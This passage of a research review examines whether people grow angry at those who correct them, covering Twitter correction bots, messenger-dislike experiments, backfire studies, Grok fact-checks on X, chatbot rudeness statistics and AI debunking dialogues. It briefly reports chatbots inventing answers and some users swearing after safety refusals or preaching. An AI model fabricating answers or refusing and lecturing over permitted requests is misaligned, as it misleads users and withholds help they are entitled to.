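| A bystander who could get angry | No | Yes, the user | Yes, a few | Yes, perhaps thousands |
| Anger has a claimant to aim at | Only the user | Yes, but absent | Yes, often a friend or relative | Yes |
| An audience that rewards outrage | No | No | To some extent | Yes |
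| The falsehood looks like wrongdoing | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| The corrector is an unlikely target | No | Yes, unless the user sides with the author | Unclear | Less so than with a note |

Moral outrage should be rare when an assistant corrects a user's own claim in a private chat. Any irritation with the assistant should come mostly from users who reject the correction, and should be worse if they have repeated the claim to others. Users who accept the correction may be annoyed with the source of the claim, especially if the source seems to have known it was false. By the logic of Landmann and Hess's bank story, they would blame a podcast host who sells brain-training courses more than an aunt who repeated the myth at dinner. Some of this annoyance will be personal anger at having been fooled rather than moral outrage.

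When a user pastes someone else's post into a private chat and asks whether it's true, the post's author is the claimant and the user is a bystander, so the Community Notes finding applies fairly well. The user will probably get angry at the author, but because the chat has no audience, they may express it in a reply under the post instead, perhaps with the assistant's answer attached. Most of the anger then wouldn't appear in the chat log. But a user who shares the author's politics and hoped the post was true has a stake in the claim, and could react much as a claimant would.

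Suppose someone in a family group chat says that a new vaccine causes infertility, and a cousin asks the AI assistant in the chat to check. The other relatives can win one another's approval by condemning the person who made the claim, but also by being kind to them. In Jordan's game, punishing earned much less trust when people also had a chance to help, so the family will probably respond with more teasing and reassurance than outrage. A group that already dislikes the person could respond with more outrage, because *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that people feel more punitive when they think others share their condemnation. The person corrected has lost face in front of people they know, so they have more reason to hit back than in a private chat. They may be most likely to target the cousin, who chose to ask the assistant.

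**A public thread where someone tags an AI** is the setting most like the original study, so most of the anger should again go to the claimant. But the AI should attract more hostility than a Community Note does, because it answers from an account that people can reply to and insult. Its corrections also don't need raters' approval before they appear, so more of them will be divisive. And the person who tags the AI is often already in an argument, which gives the losing side a reason to attack it. If enough people pile on, Sawaoka and Monin's results suggest that onlookers will start to feel sorry for the claimant and think less of the individual critics. The critics in that research were people, so it is unclear whether onlookers would also think less of the AI.

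## The case that people turn on whoever corrects them

Some experiments offer better evidence than the Community Notes study for the view that users turn on a truthful assistant. They studied the people who made the claims instead of bystanders, and found that people shared worse material after a stranger corrected them, disliked whoever brought them bad news, and reported anger on reading a correction. The argument connecting these findings is that being wrong is unpleasant, people want someone to blame, and the corrector is the nearest person. This reaction requires neither an audience nor a morally offensive falsehood, so if it occurs with human correctors, it could also occur with an assistant in a private chat.

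### Polite corrections on Twitter

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) describe a field experiment on Twitter (now X). They found 2,000 users who had tweeted a link to one of 11 political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false, and set out to correct them in public. One article claimed that Donald Trump, as a landlord, had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog.

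The correctors were bots posing as people. The researchers created 12 accounts with American men's names, bought each 1,000 followers and let them age for about three months. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the bots then replied to the tweets with very mild corrections like "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true", and linked to the Snopes page.

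The users' retweets got slightly worse anyway. Over the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources they retweeted fell by roughly 1 percent, the partisan lean of the political content rose by just over 1 percent, and the language became about 3 percent more toxic. The researchers had randomly chosen the day each user would get the reply, so they could compare users who had just received one with similar users still waiting. The replies therefore probably caused the change, although it was far too small for anyone following these accounts to notice.

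The tweets that users wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks this is because the correction affected users' attention. People spend some time on their own tweets and very little on a retweet, so someone preoccupied with a public embarrassment would slip up on retweets first. Resentment ought to show up in the tweets people write themselves, since angry people usually have something to say. The effects were also slightly larger when the bot seemed to support the user's own party. That fits embarrassment better than retaliation against an opponent, if a rebuke from one's own side is more embarrassing.

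The experiment measured what users shared later, not their hostility to the corrector. The toxic words in a retweet are someone else's, and they go to the user's followers rather than to the corrector. A user who shares a nasty post about a senator an hour after a correction may be angry at the corrector, ashamed, or distracted. The comparison also didn't include users who got some other kind of reply, so part of the effect could come from having any stranger publicly reply to an old tweet.

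The tweets were also corrected around 81 days after they were posted, according to 1Cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, a set of study notes on the paper. A message from a stranger about a link you shared nearly three months ago might be irritating even if it weren't a correction. An assistant responds within seconds to something the user has just said.

### How users treated the correcting accounts

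In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers later reported how users responded to the bots. They evidently drew on the same field experiment, since the numbers of users (2,000), articles (11) and corrections all match. Twitter's security systems stopped the bots after 1,586 corrections, of which 1,456 arrived.

Half the bots presented themselves as Democrats and half as Republicans. A day before correcting some of the users, the bot followed them and liked three of their tweets. The researchers counted a user as engaging if they replied to, liked or retweeted the correction, or deleted the original tweet. Online workers then sorted the replies by whether they accepted or resisted the correction.

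Twitter users seem to ignore most corrections. Martel and colleagues cite an earlier observational study in which users ignored 73 percent of them. Friendly contact from a bot of the user's own party raised engagement by 6.6 percentage points. Resistance rose by 5.2 points and acceptance by 1.4 points, though the increase in acceptance could easily be chance. The difference between the two increases could also be chance, so friendly contact may have encouraged both.

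A survey experiment with 1,606 people in the same paper suggests why people quarreled more with correctors who had followed them and liked their tweets. Participants felt more obliged to answer a stranger who had followed them, whether or not the stranger's message was a correction. Some of the resistant replies probably came from people who would otherwise have disagreed in silence. A user in the middle of a conversation with an assistant has an even stronger reason to answer, so a chat log may contain a lot of arguing that people would have kept to themselves on Twitter.

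Resistance can also be much milder than hostility. A user who replies with abuse is resisting the correction, but so is one who replies "I read your link and I still believe the story."

The most clearly hostile act in the experiment, blocking the bot, came before any correction. Corrections failed to reach 18 percent of the users whom an opposing-party bot had followed, compared with 4 to 6 percent in the other groups, and the researchers attributed most of this gap to blocking. Since the bot hadn't yet corrected those users, they were blocking it as a stranger whose screen name mentioned the other side's presidential candidate. When the bots corrected users without making friendly contact first, the bots' party made almost no difference to how often users resisted the correction (0.3 percentage points). An assistant that users see as belonging to the other side might therefore meet some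 hostility before it has corrected anybody.

Other people who are corrected back down without replying to the corrector. Researchers at the University of Rochester found that users on X were 32 percent more likely to delete a post if its correction note was public than if the note stayed private. Someone determined to defy the corrector would probably leave the post up.

### Disliking the bearer of bad news

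The Twitter studies don't measure what people thought of the corrector. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) comes closer, with eleven experiments on whether people dislike an innocent person who gives them bad news. Big Think's *"Shooting the messenger" is a real condition, explain scientists* describes one in which participants had a chance to win an extra $2 in a random draw involving a research assistant. Participants who heard from the assistant that they had lost found the assistant less likable. According to ZME Science, they also thought the assistant had been rooting against them, even though nothing suggested the assistant could influence the result.

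People disliked the person who delivered the news, but not a bystander. The researchers suggest that people want to make sense of chance events, and because no one intends bad luck, they attribute an intention to someone who happens to be near it.

John and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. Bad news made people want to make sense of what had happened, and strengthening that desire made them dislike the messenger more. People who disliked the messenger also tended to believe the messenger had bad motives. The last two experiments varied the motives separately from the news, and people disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well. Kindness alone may not be enough, since the psychology blogger jdt reports in *The Bearer of Bad News* that people still gave negative ratings to messengers who apologised or expressed empathy.

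Suppose a user asks an assistant to help answer an email saying they have won a foreign lottery, and the assistant tells them it's a scam. The user feels they have just lost a fortune, and the assistant is the only other party to the conversation. This is close to the experiment with the $2 draw, except that the user believed the money was already theirs. It would not be surprising if the user came to dislike the assistant. The user who believed the brain myth, by contrast, loses only the hope of using the supposedly idle part of their brain.

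Many corrections are more like the second example. They contradict the user but do the user no harm. A fact about brain scans isn't a stroke of bad luck either, so the user has less to make sense of. One of the eleven experiments also distinguished disliking a messenger from reacting to information that people merely disagree with. The findings therefore give good reason to expect some dislike when a correction is also bad news, but much weaker reason when it isn't.

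The participants rated the messenger as less likable, which is a measure of approval rather than hostility. A person can like a research assistant somewhat less over $2 and still be polite to them.

Perceived motives may help AI assistants with most users. A stranger who replies to an old tweet could have any motive, but users who ask an assistant for help can usually assume it is trying to help them, unless they suspect the company behind it of a political agenda.

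### What people feel on reading a correction

*Feeling Our Way Through Misperceptions* reports two survey experiments on self-reported emotions after a correction about the human causes of climate change, with 3,610 participants in the US and the UK. In the scenarios that participants read, the corrective information came either from experts or from a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who study and debate a public question. It consistently increased anger, frustration and anxiety, and reduced happiness and enthusiasm.

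This is direct evidence that corrections can make people angry, even with no crowd or insult involved, but weaker evidence that they get angry at the corrector. Someone who learns that humans are heating the planet could be angry with oil companies, governments, or whoever told them sunspots were the cause. The news is also upsetting in itself, and might make even someone who never held the false belief feel worse.

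If participants had been angry at the corrector, one might expect it to matter who corrected them. The experiments found no difference between experts and citizens' assemblies in how people felt or what they were willing to do, which surprised the researchers. However, Muradova argues in *Emotional Upscaling Effects of Deliberative Institutions*, based on an experiment with 3,000 people in the UK, that such assemblies can soften the negative emotions that corrections arouse.

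A Canadian public health campaign gives a better idea of how common anger is. Trevors and Ladhani (2022), in *It's Contagious! Examining Gamified Refutation Texts, Emotions, and Knowledge Retention*, recruited people through social media adverts in 2020 to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. One false claim, for example, was that COVID-19 had killed fewer people than flu typically does in a year. People who got a claim wrong saw a refutation with a short explanation. The researchers then asked some of them how the information made them feel, and offered four emoji to choose from. They first did this in a plain online survey, and later in a game with points and ranks that ran from "Newb" to "Genius". These are the reactions to the 13 refutations that appeared in both:

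| Reaction | Survey | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 36% | 38% |
| Sceptical | 29% | 23% |
| Anxious | 23% | 29% |
| Angry | 12% | 10% |

Anger was the least common reaction in both formats. In the survey, three times as many people chose happiness as chose anger after learning that they had been wrong about a pandemic.

These percentages are hard to take literally because the emoji included no neutral option. Anyone who felt nothing in particular had to pick an emotion or skip the question, so some of the happy faces may have meant indifference. The angriest people could also close the page and go uncounted. The participants had volunteered to have their knowledge tested, which makes them more like a user who asks an assistant a question than like a Twitter user who hears from a stranger. Even so, about one reaction in eight was anger, and at that rate an assistant with millions of users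 would anger a great many people.

The game seems to have made people a little less angry, but the evidence is weak. The drop from 12 to 10 percent is a very small effect (0.08 standard deviations), and the researchers didn't assign people to the two formats at random. The survey ran in May and June, and the game ran from August to December, at a later stage of the pandemic. Women made up half of the survey respondents who gave their gender and 70 percent of the players who did. The game also offered players a chance to win back a lost rank by saying how they felt, which might itself have improved their mood.

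### Whether corrections backfire

The main reply to this argument is that corrections work. But according to one respectable theory, irritation makes people cling to their false beliefs, which would make correcting them worse than useless. Trevors and Ladhani review research in which corrections that threatened people's values led to doubt, anxiety and anger, and these emotions predicted that people would reject the correction. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reason to protect a belief they value instead of to find out whether it is true. In the extreme case, this would produce a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief.

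Researchers have had trouble replicating that effect. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, they asked 388 and 532 participants to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. One group read a correction after each claim and the other did not. Both groups rated the claims again three weeks later.

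Corrections reduced belief on average, and belief in none of the 21 claims rose more often with a correction than without one. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7 percent of corrected participants raised their belief in a claim by two points or more, compared with 24 percent of participants who received no corrections. Without this comparison, a researcher might have concluded that corrections backfire on one person in eight. The second experiment produced the same pattern.

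Much of the apparent backfire may be noise. One of the claims was that Marmite, a salty British spread, consists mainly of meat. Someone with no firm view might rate this claim 3 one day and 6 three weeks later. If they read a correction in between, the increase would look like a backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how consistently the uncorrected group answered each question, and found that apparent backfires were most common for the questions people answered least consistently. The correlations between consistency and backfire were −0.61 and −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

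In an earlier review of published experiments, Swire-Thompson and two co-authors found that 81 percent of reported backfire effects came from single-question measures, which made up only half of the total. A single question is usually less reliable than several combined, because random errors in the answers can't cancel out.

In the 2022 experiments, corrections were also no more likely to backfire when participants considered the claim important or believed it strongly. The participants were paid volunteers reading neutral, sourced corrections in a questionnaire, so the result may not hold for a committed conspiracy theorist in a public argument. But most studies that reported a backfire used similar volunteers, so the type of participant can't explain why their results differed.

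Corrections rarely backfire, but they don't always do much good. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that debunking had large effects but that much of the misinformation persisted. Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help on scientific subjects. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, presents one side of that argument in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*.

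### Being annoyed and changing one's mind

The evidence on backfire is about what people believe after a correction, not how they treat the corrector. Someone could end up with a more accurate belief and still resent whoever corrected them.

It is quite ordinary to resent a correction and still accept it. A driver whose passenger points out a missed turning may snap at the passenger and then turn round at the next roundabout. The driver's temper depends on the passenger's tone, how late they are and how often this has happened before, while the decision to turn round depends on whether the passenger seems to be right. A correction likewise offers evidence about the claim and inflicts a small social injury, and the claimant can respond to both.

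Some annoyance may even depend on the correction having worked, because being corrected is embarrassing only if you suspect you were wrong. A user who remains certain that people use only 10 percent of their brains has no reason to be embarrassed when an assistant denies it, and may just conclude that the assistant is mistaken. A user who goes quiet or gets snippy may have started to doubt the claim.

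The Canadian game offers some evidence that people can be angry and still learn. It later showed players a claim they had got wrong, and 87 percent of the 67,094 who answered again got it right. Among players with equal prior knowledge, those who always reacted with anger were only about 4 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who never reacted with anger. The test was easy, since the answer was either true or false and players needed only to remember that their first choice had been wrong. It also came minutes later and measured memory more than belief. Still, if anger stopped people from taking in a correction, the gap should have been larger.

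Doubt seems to be a bigger obstacle than anger. Scepticism about the refutations predicted lower support for measures such as mask mandates about three times as strongly as anger did. A corrector who worries only about angering people could overlook those who stay calm but don't believe the correction.

A claimant's immediate response may also be a poor guide to what they believe later. During an exchange, people want to defend their position and save face. Swire-Thompson and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask about belief three weeks later, when people could concede the point without embarrassment. A user who argues with an assistant could well stop repeating the myth within weeks, but the chat log would contain only the argument.

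However, arguing against a correction may itself do harm. The *Debunking* meta-analysis found that misinformation persisted more, and corrections worked less well, when people had come up with reasons to support the misinformation. Annoyance alone may not affect what a user believes, but it can lead them to spend ten minutes defending the brain myth and coming up with such reasons.

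## Hostility toward AI corrections on X and in everyday chatbot use

Most of the evidence that people become hostile toward those who correct them concerns human correctors, or bots posing as humans. An AI corrector might avoid this hostility because people gain little by insulting software. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) provides the most striking support for that view. Users can call on Grok, X's built-in AI assistant, during a public argument. Of 50 corrections that people made in their own words, 36 drew at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 they made through Grok.

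### Fifty corrections without an insult

Caramancion picked five subjects that reliably provoke heated arguments on X: stolen elections, vaccines, crime by immigrants, climate change and supposedly staged mass shootings. For each subject, Caramancion gathered replies disputing a claim that fact-checkers had already debunked, then randomly selected ten that users had written in their own voice and ten that involved Grok. Caramancion recorded whether each correction drew an ad hominem attack within 24 hours, such as an insult or a slur on the corrector's intelligence or character, but didn't count criticism of the argument or evidence.

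| Type of correction | At least one attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's own words | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Through Grok | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

A chi-square test measures how far a table like this departs from what we would expect if the type of correction made no difference. Since 36 percent of all the corrections drew an attack, each group of 50 should then contain 18 that did and 32 that didn't. For each of the four cells, the test squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number:

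(36 − 18)²/18 + (0 − 18)²/18 + (14 − 32)²/32 + (50 − 32)²/32 = 18 + 18 + 10.125 + 10.125 = 56.25

This total would exceed 3.84 by chance only one time in twenty, so a total of 56.25 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing 56.25 by the 100 corrections and taking the square root gives an effect size, called phi, of 0.75. A phi of 1 would mean that the type of correction perfectly predicted which corrections drew attacks.

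The gap appeared in every subject. Human corrections drew attacks in six cases out of ten on climate change and on immigration, and in nine out of ten on vaccines. Fifty cases are too few to show that the true rate for Grok is zero. If it were 5 percent, 50 cases without an attack would still occur about one time in 13, but that rate would be far below the 72 percent for human corrections.

The 72 percent figure is good evidence that people attack human correctors in public. It suggests that the lack of attacks on Community Notes has more to do with X's layout than with users' respect for correctors. But the figure overstates the risk to an ordinary corrector. Caramancion included only corrections that had received at least one reply, and Martel and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter users ignore most corrections. A correction also counted as attacked if it drew a single insult, even alongside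 forty civil replies, and that insult could have come from the claimant or any bystander.

Caramancion found that none of the 50 people who involved Grok received a personal attack. This counts against the reasonable expectation that the losing side in an argument would attack whoever had called in the AI.

### Insults that the study would have missed

Caramancion counted attacks on "the correcting user", which for a Grok correction means the person who tagged Grok. Suppose someone posts that a school shooting was staged, another user tags Grok without calling the claim false, and Grok answers that the shooting happened. If the poster replies that Grok is propaganda written by liars, they are attacking the corrector, but Caramancion's definition would not count it as an attack. The poster would also probably reply beneath Grok's answer, whereas Caramancion collected replies to the tagging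 user's post.

The study examines whether people avoid being attacked when they use an AI to correct others. Whether the AI itself is attacked is a separate question, and the relevant one for private chats, where the assistant corrects the user directly.

Caramancion also counted replies that merely asked Grok whether a claim was true as Grok corrections, as long as the context was a dispute over misinformation. A question is milder than a flat contradiction and would presumably attract fewer insults even without tagging an AI. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of using an AI with the effect of asking instead of telling. A fairer test would compare questions to Grok with questions that tag no AI, and statements pasted from Grok with statements in the user's own words.

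The rule that each correction needed a reply creates another problem. Grok replies automatically to most people who tag it, and Caramancion doesn't specify whether Grok's own answer satisfied the rule. If it did, a tag that no human answered could count as a correction without an attack, while every human correction had a reply from a person. This probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if 40 of the 50 Grok corrections had no human reply, none of the other ten was attacked, and at the human rate of 72 percent the chance of that is less than 1 in 300,000. But those ten might have had one reply each while the human corrections had a dozen, which would have given far more chances for an insult.

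Finally, the people who call on Grok may differ from those who argue directly. Someone who writes "wrong again, genius" above a link to a fact-check invites insults, and people who write that way may not bother with Grok. Caramancion acknowledges that tone, phrasing and audience could all contribute, and doesn't claim that Grok prevents hostility. An experiment could test this by posting the same text in similar threads, sometimes under a person's name and sometimes as Grok's verdict.

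With a gap this wide, some real difference in how people treat the two kinds of user is likely. Its size is anyone's guess.

### How people use Grok to check posts

A user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok typically posts an answer beneath the question within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026) describe this practice in *Fact-check?* and cite a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or roughly 6,400 a day. Wack and Warren's own data suggest that use has not fallen since. Their 10 percent sample of Grok queries containing phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this" included 47,899 queries from January and February 2026, which implies about 8,000 a day. The two counts used different search methods, so the increase may not be real.

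Grok answers questions about many posts that have no displayed Community Note. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found a displayed note on only 968 (3.3 percent). Grok had answered 30,390 queries on the same posts, so any users who resent AI correctors have had ample opportunity to show it.

Caramancion's 50 Grok corrections may have had a small audience, though, which could partly explain the calm response to them. Wack and Warren also summarise an analysis of 169,137 Grok exchanges by Bobek and colleagues, which found that Grok's answers often reached few people. A direct reply from someone with a following may have been far more visible.

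People who call on Grok also risk having it disagree with them. Among 24,439 posts on which Grok gave an answer, it judged 40.0 percent true and 37.9 percent false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0 percent, and declined to judge the rest. A claimant who sees the tag thus has about the same chance of being vindicated as of being embarrassed, while a stranger who contradicts them offers no chance of vindication. The public seems to have a fair idea of these odds. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok judges a claim to be true, the median answer was between 45 and 54 percent, and the actual share of true verdicts among the clear ones was 51.4 percent. Because Grok sides with claimants about as often as against them, it may provoke less resentment than an opponent would. Caramancion's claimants had worse prospects, since fact-checkers had already found their claims false.

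#### Whether Grok gets it right

A claimant who is angry at a correction may be angry because the verdict is wrong, so the accuracy of the verdicts matters. Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. The verdicts of Grok-3, a 2025 model, matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent agreement among the fact-checkers themselves.

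Grok-3 therefore agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other. Because the fact-checkers disagreed in two cases out of five, someone who complains that Grok has misjudged their post could quite easily find a fact-checker who backs them up. Later models may do better, but disagreement among fact-checkers limits how closely any model can match them.

Wack and Warren checked newer verdicts differently, by having Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" verdicts. This shows consistency more than accuracy, because two AI systems can make the same mistake, particularly if they rely on the same web pages.

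Grok's answers also vary in how fully they refute claims. Only 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8 percent gave a verdict without any evidence, which does little more than flag the claim. A claimant can more easily dismiss Grok as biased when it cites "multiple reports" than when it links to a court ruling.

#### Tagging the bot to mock someone

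Wack and Warren noticed that some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted rather than to get an answer. When they had a language model sort the queries by sincerity, it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Bobek and colleagues coded 9.9 percent of prompts as humour, and Renault and colleagues excluded roughly 5 percent of answers as humorous. The three shares measure different things, since a rhetorical question needn't be a joke and Renault and colleagues counted answers rather than prompts.

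When a user tags Grok to mock a post's author, the user has already decided that the claim is nonsense and wants the author to be publicly contradicted. The hostility comes from a bystander and is directed at the claimant, as it was in the replies after Community Notes, and it begins before the AI has corrected anyone. A researcher who found that threads containing Grok were angrier than other threads would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the anger to Grok.

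People corrected by an AI assistant can easily object that their opponent chose the assistant. Renault and colleagues found that users who sent requests to Grok leaned Republican and those who sent them to Perplexity leaned Democratic. People may choose the assistant they expect to agree with them, or the two products may simply attract different users. Either way, someone who already associates an assistant with the other side can reject its verdict without considering the claim. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to read the replies to Grok's answers and compare reactions to welcome and unwelcome verdicts.

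### How often people are rude to chatbots

In private conversations, many people insult the AI. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* cites a 2026 report by the company Searchable, which says 33 percent of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, says the report is based on 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026.

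Surveys that ask people how they treat AI give very different answers. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* found that 7 percent of 2,000 respondents described themselves as sometimes impolite, meaning that they swear at AI or are abrupt with it. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports on a survey by the company Tidio in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once. Both results could be right, because Talker Research asked people to choose the description that suited them best, and someone who has sworn at a chatbot twice but usually says please would naturally choose "polite". Tidio also found that users can be polite and rude in the same conversation.

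The largest academic dataset makes rudeness look rare. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations, drawn at random from two weeks of traffic on the Claude website in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers never read the conversations. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a language model over them to answer the researchers' questions and passed on the totals. One question concerned the user's tone toward the AI:

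| Tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Blunt | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

"Rude" covered users who were dismissive or condescending, or who used hostile or demeaning language toward the AI. This measures hostility to the assistant better than a count of swear words does, because it specifies the target. According to NEWStalk 870, Searchable counted 19.1 swear words and slurs per 10,000 words in whatever people sent to a chatbot, but some of those were presumably aimed at other people or things.

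It can both be true that a third of users have been rude to a chatbot and that only 0.9 percent of conversations are rude. If every conversation had a 0.9 percent chance of turning rude, someone who had 45 conversations in a year would have a 33 percent chance of at least one rude one. This is only a rough illustration, because a few people probably do much of the insulting, and the two sources cover different products and use different definitions. A company worried about how users react to corrections should care mostly about the per-conversation figure, since it is closer to the risk that any one answer carries.

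The 0.9 percent figure may be somewhat low. Each conversation got a single label, so a long, businesslike exchange with one outburst could have been labelled "blunt". Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 percent of the total, and some of those may have been abusive. But the figure could instead be too high, because the labelling model might have misclassified brusqueness as contempt. With 81.5 percent of conversations in the neighbouring category, even a small rate of such errors would inflate the rude one.

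### What sets off the anger

People swear at chatbots mostly for failing to do what they asked. Summarizing the Searchable report in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, 葉 (2026) reports that 52 percent of the abusive messages followed ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood requests. Another 8 percent came after the chatbot had refused something on safety grounds or preached at the user. The remaining 40 percent had some other trigger.

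The 8 percent looks most like reactance, because a refusal takes away an option and a sermon tells people what they ought to want. If people reacted the same way to corrections of fact, we might expect "it told me I was wrong" to be a familiar complaint alongside "it lectured me". It isn't among the leading causes that 葉 lists, though it could be part of the remaining 40 percent.

Users who insulted the chatbot got their problem solved 24 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those who didn't. 葉 quotes Searchable's chief executive, who argues that politer users will get a better experience. It is equally plausible that people start swearing once a problem has already proved hopeless, which would fit the list of triggers, where anger follows failure.

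Shao and colleagues' data show how much failure people tolerate before they get rude. The researchers found friction, defined as anything that slows a user's progress toward their goal, in 49.7 percent of conversations. Both the user and the AI were at fault in 42.0 percent of these cases, typically because the user made a vague request and the AI misread it. The AI alone was responsible in 38.6 percent, mainly because it couldn't do what the user wanted (28.5 percent) or made something up (8.3 percent). The user alone was responsible in 19.4 percent.

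Rudeness occurred in 0.9 percent of all conversations and friction in 49.7 percent, so even if every rude conversation contained friction, less than 2 percent of the conversations with friction would have been rude. Users more often tried to repair the misunderstanding directly, for example by supplying missing information or correcting the AI's output. They did this in 49.7 percent of the conversations with friction (coincidentally the same figure), and in another 22.3 percent they rephrased the request. Friction was especially likely to be productive when users challenged the AI's reasoning (81.5 percent of those conversations).

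This last result is another reason not to read disagreement as hostility, since a user who pushes back on an answer is usually trying to solve the problem.

### Whether any of these records isolates a correct correction

Neither the Searchable data nor Shao and colleagues' totals separate anger at an accurate correction from anger at an assistant's mistake. This is a serious gap because the two can look identical in a log. A user who is sure that 90 percent of the brain sits idle might type "wrong, you useless thing" when the assistant denies it. Another user might type the same words after the assistant invents a court case. Unless somebody checks the facts, both messages look like complaints about a wrong answer. Some of the abuse that Searchable attributes to wrong answers could therefore have followed correct ones.

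Shao and colleagues nearly drew the distinction. Their instructions to the labelling model gave a user's "incorrect assumption" as an example cause of friction, and a false belief that the AI corrects would fit. But in the published results, the 19.4 percent that the researchers attribute to users consists entirely of vague requests (18.8 percent) and users with hostile intentions (0.6 percent). Mistaken users must be in one of those groups or among the shared faults. The results also don't connect rudeness to what triggered it.

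Shao and colleagues reprint two conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, that show a difference they would have needed to capture. In one, a user learning Thai asks whether "khao" means "hungry for rice". The assistant answers that it only means "rice", and the user goes straight on to ask about thirst. In the other, a user is trying to fix a faulty browser extension, and the assistant blames the quotation marks in the code. The user answers, "it's not the quotes we've done this before". Both assistants told the user that something was wrong, but only the second user sounds annoyed, and that user had heard the same unhelpful diagnosis before. Two examples can't show how common either reaction is, but they suggest why a count of annoyed replies is useless without a judgment of who was right.

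Although only 0.9 percent of conversations are rude, corrections could still often provoke hostility if they are rare. Suppose the assistant correctly contradicts a user's belief in 2 percent of conversations. If every rude conversation were a reaction to one of those corrections, 45 percent of corrected users would have been rude, and the overall rate would still be 0.9 percent. That extreme is implausible, because many people swear at chatbots for plain incompetence. But the overall rate is consistent with 5 or 10 percent of corrected users being rude, which would make corrections much more likely than other answers to provoke rudeness.

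Researchers could answer the question with logs of this size if they labelled them differently. They would first find the conversations in which a user states a checkable claim and the assistant contradicts it, then have people who can't see the user's reaction decide who was right, and then code the user's next message for hostility and its target. If the 2 percent assumption holds, a dataset like Shao and colleagues' would contain about 5,000 correct corrections. At the ordinary rate, about 45 of those users would be rude. If corrections doubled that rate, about 90 would be, a difference far too large to be chance. People who state false claims may be ruder to begin with, so the best comparison would be with similar users whose mistaken claims the assistant let pass.

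Future logs from Claude may be harder to interpret. On November 12, 2026, Anthropic began to enforce a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban doesn't cover an ordinary outburst, but users who have heard of it may hold back anyway. Researchers could then learn little from a fall in insults about how users feel when an assistant corrects them. Experiments in which an AI tries to refute a user's belief avoid most of these problems, because the researchers know in advance that the user is mistaken and can ask how the conversation felt.

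## What happens when an AI refutes a belief in a private conversation

Since 2024, psychologists have run experiments in which an AI tries to talk people out of a belief. Participants' confidence in the belief usually falls, and most stay to the end of the conversation. Few of the researchers asked whether participants got angry at the AI, so we know much less about that. In the experiment that came closest to asking, people felt slightly more threatened by a corrector they thought was an AI than by one they thought was human.

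### How a debunking dialogue works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Someone who thinks NASA staged the moon landings would go through these steps:

1. The participant describes the theory in their own words and gives their reasons, such as a flag that seems to flutter where there is no wind.
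2. An AI model condenses the description into one sentence, and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers leave out anyone who rates it below 50.
3. The participant exchanges three rounds of messages with a model that has the belief, the reasons and the rating in its instructions, along with an order to "very effectively persuade" people to drop the theory. It might reply that a rod along the top edge held the flag out.
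4. The participant rates the same sentence again.

The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic so the researchers could measure how much ratings changed without a refutation.

Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 percent. In the first of the two experiments, it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27.4 percent of participants finished below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The effect was still there two months later. Nearly three quarters of the participants, however, still rated their theory at 50 or above after talking with the AI.

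The AI also reduced belief in theories about contested subjects. Belief fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group for theories about fraud in the 2020 US election, and by 11.8 points more for theories about COVID-19. The effect was only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. This is roughly what reactance theory would predict, but people who care about a theory may also know more arguments for it, which would make the effect smaller even if the correction didn't irritate them.

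### Why the dialogues change minds

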